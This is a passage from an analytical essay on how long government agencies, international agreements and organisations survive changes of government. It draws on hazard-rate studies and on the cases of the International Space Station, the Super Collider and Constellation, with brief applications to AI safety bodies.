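If new majorities can close agencies this often, insulation may do little to protect them. Lewis tested this on almost the same data by comparing agencies with and without particular protections. The hazard ratios below are calculated from his coefficients, and the survival figures are his estimates.

| Feature | Hazard ratio | Chance of lasting 50 years |
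|---|---|---|
| Statute created the agency | 0.54 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Exempt from White House budget review | 0.30 | About 60%, against 20% |
| Leaders have fixed terms | 0.63 | About 35%, against 25% |
| Law limits how many leaders one party may hold | 0.46 | More than twice as high |
| A board or commission runs the agency | 1.99 | About a third as high |

The commission form, the usual model for an independent agency, by itself doubled the hazard of termination. Multiplying the hazard ratios shows that a commission whose members had fixed terms was still about 25 per cent more at risk than an ordinary agency with a single head. If the law also required party balance, the commission was about 40 per cent less at risk than the single-headed agency. Lewis suggests that commissions are easy targets because critics have often called them slow and inefficient.

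Fixed terms had the weakest statistical support of the five, and an agency that keeps them can still lose its independence. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

Exemption from budget review looks like the best protection in the table, but only 39 agencies had it. Most were government corporations, such as the railway company Amtrak, or offices that belonged to Congress or the courts. Lewis lists only seven with an explicit exemption in law. He counted an agency as exempt if it had ever gained the exemption, which could exaggerate the benefit because agencies that lasted longer had more time to gain it. He found an even larger effect for agencies that presidents could not reorganise, but advised caution because only one of those ended during the period.

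Congress may have given the strongest protections to agencies that already had powerful supporters and would have lasted anyway. Lewis controlled for the type of work an agency did, whether it had its own line in the budget and whether it was created under divided government, and the protected agencies still lasted longer. But he had no measure of each agency's support among the groups it served, so his results cannot separate the effect of the protections from that of policy feedback.

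Congress can still close an agency that is insulated from the president, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office by statute in 1972 to advise members on science and technology, and as a congressional office it was exempt from White House budget review. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects outside its original remit, such as health care. The Democratic majority overlooked the expansion, but Republicans closed the office in 1995 after winning Congress, describing this as a cut to the legislature's own spending.

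The same Congress also tried to abolish the National Endowment for the Arts, a federal agency that gives grants to artists and arts organisations, but only cut its yearly budget from about $162 million to $99 million. The endowment probably survived partly because state arts agencies, museums and orchestras across the country could lobby for it, while the technology office mainly served congressional committees. President Bill Clinton was also willing to defend the endowment, so the comparison cannot show how much this network contributed.

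### How the risk changes with age

In 1967 the economist Anthony Downs argued that the older an agency is, the less likely it is to die, because it builds ties with the groups it serves. Under the theory that founding coalitions protect their agencies, the risk of death should instead rise with age, because those coalitions break up over time. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that the risk first rises and then falls.

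In their model, a politician who creates an agency does not know how often it will fail or act against her wishes. Such failures are rare, so she learns slowly, raising her estimate of the failure rate after each one and lowering it after each quiet period. Closing the agency costs money and is practically irreversible, so she waits until her estimate passes a threshold. This threshold is higher than the cost of closure alone would justify, because waiting brings more information. Few new agencies have had time to fail often enough to reach it. Among older agencies, the worst have already been closed, and many of the rest have long records of good conduct.

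The 398 agencies in the study broadly fitted this pattern, with the risk of ending rising and then falling, but the timing is uncertain. The paper's abstract puts the peak at five years, while its conclusion puts it at twelve. In the most flexible estimate, the risk was highest in the second and fifth years, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The odds of ending were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first, but that difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The evidence for a later decline is somewhat stronger. If the pattern held for AI safety bodies, those that opened in 2023 would face some of their highest risk between 2025 and 2028.

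A falling hazard rate does not show that an agency becomes safer with age. Suppose half of all agencies always face a 10 per cent risk of termination each year and the other half 1 per cent. The average risk starts at 5.5 per cent. After twenty years most of the high-risk agencies have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 2.2 per cent, although no individual agency's risk has changed.

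Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large, even though politicians often justify closures as a way to save money. They attribute this to the immediate costs of closing an agency, such as severance pay, moving its programmes, and spending elsewhere to win votes for the closure. The effect weakened when they controlled for the number of new agencies the government created each year, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant.

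### Ministers and agencies in Britain

Britain has fewer veto points than the United States, so turnover might be even more dangerous to agencies there. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James and colleagues (2015) studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These units of central government deliver services under a chief executive who has to meet performance targets. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Missing targets did not make closure more likely, and the agencies that replaced the closed ones performed no better. Agencies that relied less on the government's budget had some protection from closure.

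These results matter for turnover within one government, because a new minister may come from the same party as the old one. They also give reason not to treat an agency's survival as a sign of effectiveness. In 2020 Matt Hancock, then health secretary, announced the abolition of Public Health England and promised only to consult on the future of its work to improve the population's health. That work had taken up most of the agency's budget before the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*.

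In *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) reached a different conclusion about turnover. They studied 723 other public bodies between 1985 and 2008, of which 420 ended. They excluded executive agencies and focused on bodies that governments keep at arm's length, often to convince outsiders that decisions will be stable, fair or expert. They expected an agency to be more likely to be terminated the further the current government's policies were from those of its founding government. But the hazard ratio for this distance was 1.00, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.89 to 1.12.

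An agency's purpose mattered much more. Regulators had half the hazard of bodies whose main job was to represent groups such as consumers. The researchers think this is because investors rely on a regulator's reputation, so a government that closes a regulator damages its own credibility. Bodies that existed to supply expertise had a hazard ratio of 0.76, but the evidence for this was weaker. AI safety institutes may likewise be easier to close if they only give advice than if they set rules that companies plan around.

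The two British studies can both be right, since they covered different kinds of body and measured turnover differently. A minister has more direct control over an executive agency than over an independent regulator. Britain's governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997, which limits what Greasley and Hanretty could learn about hostile successors. They suggest that parties may spare each other's agencies for fear of retaliation, as in de Figueiredo's model, or that agencies may adapt to each new government just enough to make abolition unnecessary. In the second case, an agency could survive many changes of government without keeping to its original purpose.

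Tony Blair's government set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after a series of food scares, to separate food safety from the ministry that promoted farming. After the 2010 election, press reports said the new Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition might abolish it. The coalition kept the agency but moved responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was what sellers claimed back to departments run by ministers. In 2013 horse meat turned up in products sold as beef, and the National Audit Office and the chair of a parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

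Advisory bodies have been much easier to remove. O'Leary (2015) found that they were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger in the coalition's 2010 plan to cut the number of public bodies. Age also made a difference, but political turnover had no significant effect. The number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in 2022, according to the Institute for Government's *Abolishing public bodies* (2023). Lewis excluded advisory bodies from his US data, so his figures probably understate the risk to a small expert panel.

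Governments can also reorganise agencies to remove the protections that earlier governments gave them. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every agency in the Swedish executive between 1960 and 2014, argues that governments often reorganise agencies for this reason. If so, some of the mergers that look routine in the US and British data were meant to remove such protections.

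### Applying the estimates to recent closures

Lewis's data end in 1997 and span a change in how agencies can be abolished. For most of the period from 1945 to 1984, a US president could propose to merge or abolish agencies, and the plan took effect unless Congress stopped it. That power lapsed after the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, so a president now needs a new law to abolish an agency that Congress created. The early data may therefore overstate the risk of formal abolition today, but the coding rule would miss much of what the Trump administration did to agencies in 2025.

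Brovko reports in *The UK wants to streamline government* that Keir Starmer's Labour government has announced a review of hundreds of public bodies, which could be closed, merged or moved into a department. The review is consistent with Greasley and Hanretty's finding that high public debt increased the risk to agencies more under left-wing governments than under right-wing ones. But their estimates are based on years when British debt was at most 52.5 per cent of national income, and by 2025 it was over 90 per cent.

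## Statistics and experiments on broken international commitments

International agreements seem to last longer than government agencies. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko applied survival analysis to 7,966 international agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012. About 20 per cent ended during that period. The average agreement was in force for about 15 of those years, so on average roughly 1.3 per cent of the agreements in force ended each year, a third of the rate for Lewis's agencies.

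### Treaties and executive agreements

Only 5 per cent of the agreements were treaties. Some law professors had argued that the United States could give up treaties, since an executive agreement is just as binding under international law. Oona Hathaway thought treaties were the less reliable form, partly because a president can leave one more easily than an agreement that Congress approved. The political scientist Lisa Martin took the opposite view. A president has to work and make concessions to win the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and one who doesn't intend to keep a promise is unlikely to bother. Other governments can therefore take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the president intends to keep the promise.

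Nyarko used *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's yearly list of agreements, to test which form lasts longer. He counted an agreement as ended if it was on one year's list and missing from the next. He then estimated a Cox model that controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject (in 38 groups) and the partner country. Some versions also controlled for the president's strength in the Senate, measured by each party's seats and how consistently its members voted together. Treaties lasted significantly longer in every version.

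He could not separate executive agreements that Congress had authorised from those that rested on presidential power alone. Earlier studies put the second group at 5 to 6 per cent of all agreements. He therefore removed up to a tenth of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, and the gap remained.

For what he calls a typical agreement, Nyarko estimates a 50 per cent chance that an executive agreement made in 1982 had broken down by 2012, compared with 15 per cent for a treaty. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 2.3 per cent a year for the executive agreement and 0.5 per cent for the treaty, but the real risk changes as an agreement ages.

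The 50 per cent figure is probably too high. Nyarko also reports probabilities of 40 and 14 per cent, which he describes as the chance that an agreement that had lasted until the end of the period would break down then. The two pairs of numbers are consistent if 0.5 and 0.15 are cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over the years and are not themselves probabilities. With a cumulative hazard of *H*, the share of agreements that have ended is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is 39 per cent for 0.5 and 14 per cent for 0.15. His regression estimates support this reading, since in them a treaty's hazard is between 27 and 31 per cent of an executive agreement's, and 0.15 is 30 per cent of 0.5.

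| | Executive agreement | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ended within 30 years, as published | 50% | 15% |
| Constant yearly hazard | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Ended within 30 years, recalculated | 39% | 14% |
| Constant yearly hazard | 1.7% | 0.5% |

The gap is still large after the correction. But the "typical" agreement is a Reagan-era defence agreement with Mexico, and only 1 per cent of defence agreements are treaties, so the treaty figure depends heavily on how treaties on other subjects fared.

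Nyarko also tested Martin's explanation that treaties last because they are hard to get approved. If it is right, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president is weak in the Senate. Treaties had a 73 per cent lower hazard than executive agreements when the president was weak and a 69 per cent lower hazard when the president was strong. The difference fits Martin's explanation but is small, and Nyarko called the evidence preliminary. Presidents needed votes from the other party throughout the period, so their strength in the Senate varied little.

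### Whether age measures strength

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had left out the most important variable, how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short by design. The United States made four food-aid agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, each with a different list of goods and quantities. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos compared this to counting a patient's last hospital visit as a death when the visits ended because a broken leg had healed.

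Her own data come from a random sample of 234 agreements in the United Nations' treaty collection. Of the 76 that included the United States, the executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have an end date and to deal with unpredictable conditions, such as commodity prices.

By a rough calculation, planned expiry could account for the whole of the corrected gap. Suppose no treaty had an end date and 14 per cent broke down within 30 years, and that executive agreements without an end date were equally reliable. If 30 per cent of executive agreements were due to expire within the 30 years, about 40 per cent would have ended by then. Nyarko's controls for subject and partner would remove part of this effect, but agreements on the same subject can still have different planned lengths. His partial answer is that governments may choose an early end date because they doubt each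 other's reliability.

Koremenos also argues that a permanent agreement may last because it requires little of its members. The United States has stayed in the convention against racial discrimination, which required few changes in US behaviour. The 1962 coffee agreement had a fixed term but committed the United States to supporting a price cartel, contrary to its usual free-market policy.

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, pointed out that *Treaties in Force* doesn't give the reason an agreement ended. The United States may have withdrawn, its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. The list also includes agreements that a party has violated or that everyone has forgotten. The forgotten ones, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts", exist mainly on paper, like hollowed-out agencies.

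He also doubted that presidents choose treaties to impress other governments. In two well-known arms control cases, US senators insisted on a treaty. A president may also choose a treaty because the Senate already supports the agreement. In either case, the agreements that become treaties may be the ones that would have lasted anyway.

Nyarko's finding that treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements still holds despite these objections, and it is evidence against the claim that treaties are generally less durable. But he has not shown that turning a given executive agreement into a treaty would make it last longer. He also has not shown how a change of president affects either form, because his controls describe the presidents who signed the agreements but not their successors.

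Koremenos's case for fixed terms applies to any agreement on AI testing, because AI is at least as unpredictable as the price of coffee. But if countries signed a series of short agreements, each one would look fragile in Nyarko's data.

### The growth of non-binding agreements

*Treaties in Force* leaves out non-binding agreements, which presidents increasingly prefer. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) built the first databases of non-binding US agreements, partly through freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty federal agencies. They coded over 3,000 agreements and concluded that most of the consequential agreements of the previous three administrations were non-binding. Over the same decades, presidents made fewer treaties and fewer binding executive agreements.

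| President | Treaties sent to the Senate per year | Executive agreements signed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 | 230 |
| Barack Obama | About 5 | 148 |

Donald Trump sent only five treaties to the Senate in the first three and a half years of his first term, and Joe Biden had sent three by the end of 2022.

The main attraction of non-binding agreements is that the president can make them without Congress. When a House committee asked in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Presidents also claim the power to make non-binding agreements on practically any topic. They had no general duty to report these agreements to Congress or publish them until September 2023, when a law took effect that covers only some of them.

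Bradley and colleagues argue that non-binding agreements often work much like binding ones, because international law depends largely on reciprocity and reputation. That may be true while the government that made the agreement is in office. It is hard to test whether it remains true under a successor, because there has been no central list of such agreements from which to calculate a hazard rate. In Martin's theory, a non-binding agreement should be the weakest signal, since it requires the least from the president. But if the Senate will approve almost nothing, even a fully committed president has to use the weak form, so other governments learn little from the choice.

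Negotiators still have reasons to want a binding text. Hathaway notes in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that a country that breaks a binding agreement may damage its reputation and face retaliation from its partners, even when no court is likely to enforce the agreement.

### Leaving international organisations

Formal withdrawals from international organisations are rare. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. The dataset includes only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. If 150 countries each belonged to 50 organisations, three and a half withdrawals a year would end about one membership in 2,100 annually.

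Countries were more likely to leave an international organization if their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or if their power was declining. A declining country has a reason to force a renegotiation before its bargaining position gets worse. When a powerful member left, that also made others more likely to leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years.

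Nationalism and populism did not systematically predict withdrawal, because many nationalist governments stay in the organisations they criticise. However, the political scientist Seung-Whan Choi concluded in 2022 that nationalism was an important driver of withdrawal.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see most withdrawals as attempts to bargain for change. By some calculations governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. In 2018, for example, Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for the United States, and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. The proportion may be higher for regional bodies. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi found more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and more than 50 departures. If a threat came before every departure, governments carried out around 40 per cent of them.

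About half of the countries that leave an international organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under Ronald Reagan and rejoined about two decades later, under George W. Bush in 2003. It left again under Trump in 2018, returned under Biden in 2023, and in 2025 announced a third departure, which takes effect on 31 December 2026. Long absences would be a problem for a safety body, because a member's return would be of little use once the danger the body was monitoring had arrived.

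In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful of these were among the roughly 90 formal organisations to which the United States belongs, and some, such as the UN University, do not have states as members. The administration stayed in organisations where the country has the most influence, including the World Bank.

Counts of withdrawals don't include the damage a government does to an international organization while remaining a member. The United States, for example, has paid its UN dues late or not at all and has blocked the appointment of appeal judges at the World Trade Organization.

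Countries that leave international organisations face penalties, though these may not deter the leader who decides to leave. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) reports that countries that withdrew were less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and that other states became less willing to sign treaties with them. But the material losses from leaving economic organisations, which make up more than half of the total, were limited on average. Both reputational penalties fall on the country and may arrive after the leader has left office.

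### How often international organisations die

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 216 (39 per cent) of the 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2006 had ceased to exist. Those with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, she identified outside shocks as a leading reason that organisations end. Governments often preferred to set up a new organisation rather than reform an old one, so the end of an organisation doesn't always mean they gave up on its task.

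Size and importance give international organisations some protection against dying out. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones.

Member withdrawals do not usually end an international organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that there was a general link, though the departure of founding members does raise the risk. The remaining members may also find it easier to agree once the member with the most unusual views has gone. The World Health Organization's members concluded a pandemic treaty after the United States announced its departure, and the two researchers suspect that they might not have managed it if the United States had still been negotiating.

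Counting the international organisations that still formally exist also overstates how durable they are. The political scientist Julia Gray reported in 2018 that only about half of international economic organisations were functioning. The rest were dead or "zombies" that still existed but made little progress towards their goals.

### Alliances after a change of leader

None of these counts isolates leadership turnover, but Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel isolated it for military alliances in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), using data from 1919 to 1989. They reasoned that a new leader who depends on the same groups as the last one has little reason to change policy, so they recorded whether each new leader relied on different supporters, such as another party, class, region or ethnic group.

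In non-democracies, a change in the government's supporters made it more likely to break an alliance before it was due to end. The study found no such effect in democracies. A later study by Mattes, Leeds and Royce Carroll found a similar pattern in United Nations votes, where changes of supporters shifted countries' positions more in non-democracies than in democracies.

One explanation is that democratic leaders of every party have to win over many of the same voters and work through the same legislature. This seems to conflict with the evidence on US agencies, whose risk of closure rose sharply when the other party took full control. But an alliance usually serves an interest that both main parties recognise, and breaking one can endanger the country within a single term, whereas an agency may have been one party's project from the start.

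The alliance data also end in 1989, and during the Cold War the main political parties in Western countries had a shared enemy. The data are therefore weak evidence about agreements that divide political parties, as the Paris climate agreement has divided Democrats and Republicans. An AI agreement would be as stable as an alliance only if the main parties all thought it served the country.

### Whether voters punish broken promises

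Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the approval a leader loses by making a commitment and then breaking it. Audience costs are hard to measure from historical cases because leaders who expect heavy punishment usually keep their word. Michael Tomz avoided this problem with a survey experiment in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007).

In one experiment, a representative sample of American adults considered a scenario in which a country sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out of the conflict. In another, the president threatened to send troops but did not send them. The invasion succeeded in both, so the only difference was the broken threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when there had been a threat, and many respondents explained that the president had damaged the country's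 reputation.

Later experiments made the penalty for backing down from a threat look less certain. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that presidents lost much less approval if they said new information had changed their minds. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed in 2016 that some people disapproved of the president for making the threat at all, so not all of the penalty was for inconsistency.

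In Tomz's experiment, the same president made the promise and broke it. A successor who drops a predecessor's commitment is not being inconsistent, and may even be keeping a campaign promise. Audience costs may therefore discourage leaders from breaking their own commitments but do little to make their successors keep them.

Four US survey experiments by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) come closer to the successor's situation, because they were run during Trump's first term, when the president was leaving organisations that earlier presidents had joined. Democrats tended to oppose withdrawal and Republicans to support it. People were also more likely to favour leaving when the question presented it as good for the national interest. On these results, a president whose own voters dislike an organisation might gain support by leaving it, which would make the political cost *P* in the earlier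 inequality negative.

Foreigners could also punish a broken promise, and the effect depends on whom they blame. If a reputation for keeping or breaking promises belongs to the leader, it disappears when the leader goes, but if it belongs to the country, each new leader inherits it and can protect or damage it. Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth examined this in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), using one experiment about unnamed countries and another about a detailed conflict between the United States and Iran. The country's past behaviour had a large effect on what people expected it to do next, and the individual leader's had a moderate effect. The leader's record mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision.

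These results suggest that a successor cannot shed a bad national reputation just by being new, but can improve on it somewhat. They also suggest that foreign governments will pay more attention to who is in office when one person can end a commitment alone. But the experiments measured reputations for standing firm in a conflict. A reputation for keeping agreements might work differently, since a country can be stubborn in a crisis and still keep its treaties.

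Hypothetical scenarios also differ from real elections. Respondents read about one broken promise and give their opinion within minutes. Real voters may never hear about it, or may hear their own party's defence of it first, and they vote months or years later with many other issues in mind. Suppose a broken promise raises disapproval by 16 points among people who know about it, but only a quarter of voters find out and only a tenth of those it turns against the leader change their vote. The leader then loses 0.4 per cent of the vote. Most leaders could safely ignore that loss, though it could decide a very close election.

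Most of these experiments also used members of the American public, whereas the people who decide whether to trust a country's next promise are mainly foreign officials, who can study its laws and opposition parties as well as its past behaviour. Real leaders also choose which promises to break, rather than having them assigned at random as in an experiment. They are most likely to break the ones their supporters never liked, for which the penalty would be smaller than the average in any experiment.

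## The space station programme from 1984 to 2026

The politicians who tried to end the US space station programme in the early 1990s thought voters wanted them to. They failed, and the International Space Station was still in orbit in December 2026. The US presidency had changed hands seven times since the programme began, six times between parties.

Ronald Reagan announced the programme in January 1984. He told NASA, the US space agency, to build a permanently crewed station within a decade and to invite other countries to join. NASA expected to spend $8 billion building it, according to Smith's *Space Stations* (2005), a history written for Congress. In 1988 Canada, Japan and a group of European countries signed agreements to contribute another $8 billion of hardware.

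By 1993 the plans had gone through seven major redesigns, as Smithsonian magazine's *How Cold War Politics Shaped the International Space Station* recounts. Congress had provided $11.4 billion, but NASA had built little hardware and launched none of it. When Bill Clinton took office that January, NASA disclosed that costs had grown by another $1 billion, and Clinton gave the agency 90 days to find a cheaper design.

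### The vote of June 1993

On 23 June 1993 the House of Representatives voted on an amendment to end the programme. The Congressional Record's *House of Representatives* (1993) lists 215 votes for the amendment and 216 against. The real margin was wider than the one vote by which people often say the station survived.

Four of the 215 votes came from the delegates of Washington, DC, Puerto Rico, Guam and the US Virgin Islands, who could vote at that stage of a bill but not in the full House. Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 253* gives the count without them, 211 to 216. Under a rule reproduced in govinfo's *Deschler-Brown Precedents, Volume 14, Chapter 30*, the House had to vote again immediately without the delegates if their votes decided a question. So if one member had switched sides, the amendment would have passed by 216 to 215 and then failed by 212 to 215, unless other members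 changed their minds. The amendment to end the station would have needed three switches to pass the second vote.

The bill only authorised spending. Five days later the House voted on the money itself and kept the station by 220 to 196, according to the American Institute of Physics bulletin *House Approves Space Station Funding; Outlook on SSC, NSF* (1993). In September the Senate also voted to keep it, by 59 to 40, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Bid to Halt U.S.-Russia Space Station*.

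Still, the programme was in real danger. *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reports that the House had kept it by 237 to 181 a year earlier, and that 114 new members had arrived since. Because Congress funds NASA every year, opponents could keep trying to end the station. Smith counts 22 failed attempts to do so through NASA funding bills between 1991 and 2000, and none in the next few years, after a crew had moved in.

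### Russia's entry and the 1998 agreement

In 1993 the heads of Russia's space programme proposed merging their planned station with the American one. The White House announced a preliminary agreement that September. Under Reagan the station had been a show of Western strength against the Soviet Union, but under Clinton it was meant to support Russia's economy and encourage Russia to stop spreading missile technology. NASA also said that Russia's participation would save $2 billion, although it later paid Russia about $800 million for its cooperation.

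In June 1994 the House rejected another attempt to end the station, by 278 to 155. AIP (1994) attributed the result to the redesign, the cost-cutting and the agreement with Russia. All three happened within a year, and the White House also lobbied hard, so the vote cannot show how much the station's new foreign-policy purpose mattered by itself.

The partners signed a new Intergovernmental Agreement in January 1998. *Structuring Future International Cooperation*, by Cline, Finarelli and two colleagues, explains how it worked. All four had been involved with the station since it was a NASA proposal, so they were partly judging their own work. The agreement sets out the governments' political commitments. Separate memoranda between NASA and each of the other space agencies sit below it, followed by detailed arrangements that officials can change without reopening the agreement.

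The partners decide by consensus. If they can't agree, NASA, as chair, makes the decision, and the others can appeal to a higher level. The partners deliberately left one dispute unresolved. The US Defense Department wanted to be free to use the station for national security work, while Canada, Europe and Japan wanted it used for "exclusively peaceful purposes". In an exchange of letters, the governments agreed that each partner would decide what counted as "peaceful" use of the parts it supplied.

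The 1988 agreements had no procedure for admitting a new partner, so bringing in Russia meant renegotiating almost everything, which took about as long as the first negotiation. Cline and colleagues concluded that negotiators should agree on a process for handling changes instead of trying to foresee them. In 2001, for example, the partners quarrelled over Russia's plan to fly a paying tourist to the station. They settled it by using an existing panel to write selection and training rules.

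Legally, the agreement is quite weak. It is a treaty for every other partner but only an executive agreement for the United States, and executive agreements ended sooner on average than treaties in Nyarko's data. Any partner may leave after a year's notice, and each partner's financial obligations depend on its legislature providing the money. The exit terms do protect the station. If Canada leaves, for example, it must make sure the United States can still operate the robotic arm Canada built.

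### Why the station survived

Five explanations for the programme's survival are common, but they apply to different periods. Hardware in orbit and Russian participation cannot explain why it survived the summer of 1993, because in June of that year the station had neither.

Contracts and jobs were already important by then. Supporters told the House that the station provided 75,000 jobs in 37 states, a NASA estimate that included indirect employment. The members from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the work took place, voted almost unanimously to keep it. But 18 of California's 52 members voted to end the programme, although the state had two of the three main contractors. One of them, Anthony Beilenson, said that many station workers lived in his district.

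Barter made the station easier for the partners to defend at home. Each partner owes a share of the common running costs, 12.8 per cent in Japan's case, and NASA can also charge for launches. Legislatures dislike sending money abroad, so the partners mostly pay in goods and services. Europe, for instance, paid European companies to build two connecting modules for NASA in exchange for a space shuttle flight for its Columbus laboratory. The two sides only had to agree that the exchange was fair, and did not try to match the dollar values exactly. A European government that wanted to stop paying would therefore have had to cancel work at its own companies.

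Even so, barter didn't make the partners' commitments safe from changes of government. In 1994, a newly elected Canadian government nearly withdrew to reduce its deficit. In the same decade, Europe gave up its plans for a crewed spaceplane and a free-flying laboratory. That left the station as its only human spaceflight programme, which gave it more reason to stay.

Cline and colleagues note that people identify large space programmes with the president who starts them, although the programmes last much longer than a presidency. Bringing in Russia gave the station a foreign-policy purpose, and so gave Clinton his own reason to support a project that a Republican had started.

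NASA later became technically dependent on its partners, though it had tried to avoid this. It originally planned a station that would work without any foreign parts. Canada's arm was the first exception, because NASA needed it for assembly. Members of Congress tried to keep Russia out of essential roles, but a Russian module, Zvezda, became the crew's living quarters, and Russian Soyuz capsules were the only lifeboats. This allowed Russia to bargain hard. Zvezda also ran late, and NASA paid for a substitute control module in case Zvezda never arrived.

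After the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, NASA grounded its shuttles for 30 months, and Russian spacecraft kept the station crewed and supplied. However, US law barred NASA from paying Russia for station services unless Russia complied with rules against helping Iran's weapons programmes. With the free flights that Russia owed due to run out in 2006, Congress relaxed the ban in late 2005 to keep the station running. This weakened a law meant to discourage the spread of missile technology, which had been one of Clinton's reasons for bringing Russia into the programme.

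The last explanation is the money already spent. Even a successor who ignores past spending has more reason to finish a partly built station, because less remains to pay before it becomes useful. This argument was weak in 1993, as the fate of another large science project shows, but it became much stronger after the first modules reached orbit in 1998.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a machine for colliding protons in a circular tunnel under Texas. On 24 June 1993, a day after the space station narrowly escaped cancellation, the House voted by 280 to 150 to cancel the collider (AIP, *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider*, 1993). The Senate voted by 57 to 42 to keep it (AIP, *Back from the Precipice*, 1993). In October the House voted by 282 to 143 to insist on cancellation (AIP, *House Vote on Termination of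 the SSC*, 1993), and the Senate gave way.

| | Space station, 1993 | Super Collider, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Built so far | Nothing in orbit | 11 to 14 miles of a 54-mile tunnel |
| Cost still to come | $17.4 billion by NASA's estimate for the design with Russia, without launches | About $9 billion |
| Jobs and contracts, according to supporters | 75,000 jobs in 37 states | 45,000 contracts in 48 states |
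| Foreign partners | Agreements signed in 1988 | Little money |
| Senate vote to keep it | 59 to 40 | 57 to 42 |
| Last House vote of the year | 220 to 196 to keep it | 282 to 143 to end it |

The government had spent about $2 billion on the collider, and crews had dug 11 miles of tunnel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terminating the Super Collider*; Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) gives 14 miles. By either figure, the collider was closer to completion than the station and needed less money to finish, so past spending can't explain why Congress chose the station. Some members also applied the argument about past spending selectively. Jerrold Nadler of New York told the House that stopping the collider after spending billions would be foolish, shortly after voting to end the station, which had already cost far more.

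Wide distribution of contracts doesn't distinguish the station from the collider either, since the collider had contracts in more states. The amount of work in each place may have mattered more. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) judged that the station supported far more jobs than the collider and that those jobs were spread more widely. A collider spokesman said the project was big enough to be noticed but too small for its jobs to save it.

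The clearest difference between the station and the collider is in foreign commitments. The House first voted on ending the station programme in 1991, three years after the station's foreign partners had signed agreements. The collider's managers were still looking for foreign money while Congress debated cancelling it. James Traficant, an Ohio Democrat who supported the collider, asked why any country would commit to a project that Congress tried to kill every six months.

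But the station and the collider also differed in other ways. Clinton had ordered a cheaper station, while the collider's estimated cost had risen from about $4 billion to almost $11 billion. Investigators had criticised the collider's accounts, and its supporters had angered the House by excluding critics from the committee that negotiated with the Senate. NASA's administrator made more than 100 calls to wavering members before the station vote, whereas sources describe Clinton's efforts for the collider as anything from moderate to almost nonexistent. Comparing only two projects with so many differences can rule out some explanations but cannot show which of the others was decisive.

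### Constellation

In 2004 George W. Bush set NASA the goal of returning people to the Moon. The resulting programme, Constellation, included two new rockets, a crew capsule called Orion and a lunar lander. In February 2010, after NASA had spent about $9 billion on the programme, Barack Obama proposed cancelling it.

Congress had already barred NASA from ending Constellation without its approval, and the ban stayed in force until April 2011 because Congress was late in passing a new budget. In January 2011, NASA's inspector general warned that the agency would spend up to $215 million by the end of February on work it might otherwise have cancelled or cut back.

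An act of October 2010 accepted the end of Constellation but required NASA to keep developing Orion and to build a large new rocket, the Space Launch System. NASA had to use existing contracts, workers and shuttle or Constellation technology where practicable. Much of the industrial programme therefore continued for years without a plan to land anyone on the Moon. The law called for the rocket to be ready by the end of 2016, but it first flew in November 2022.

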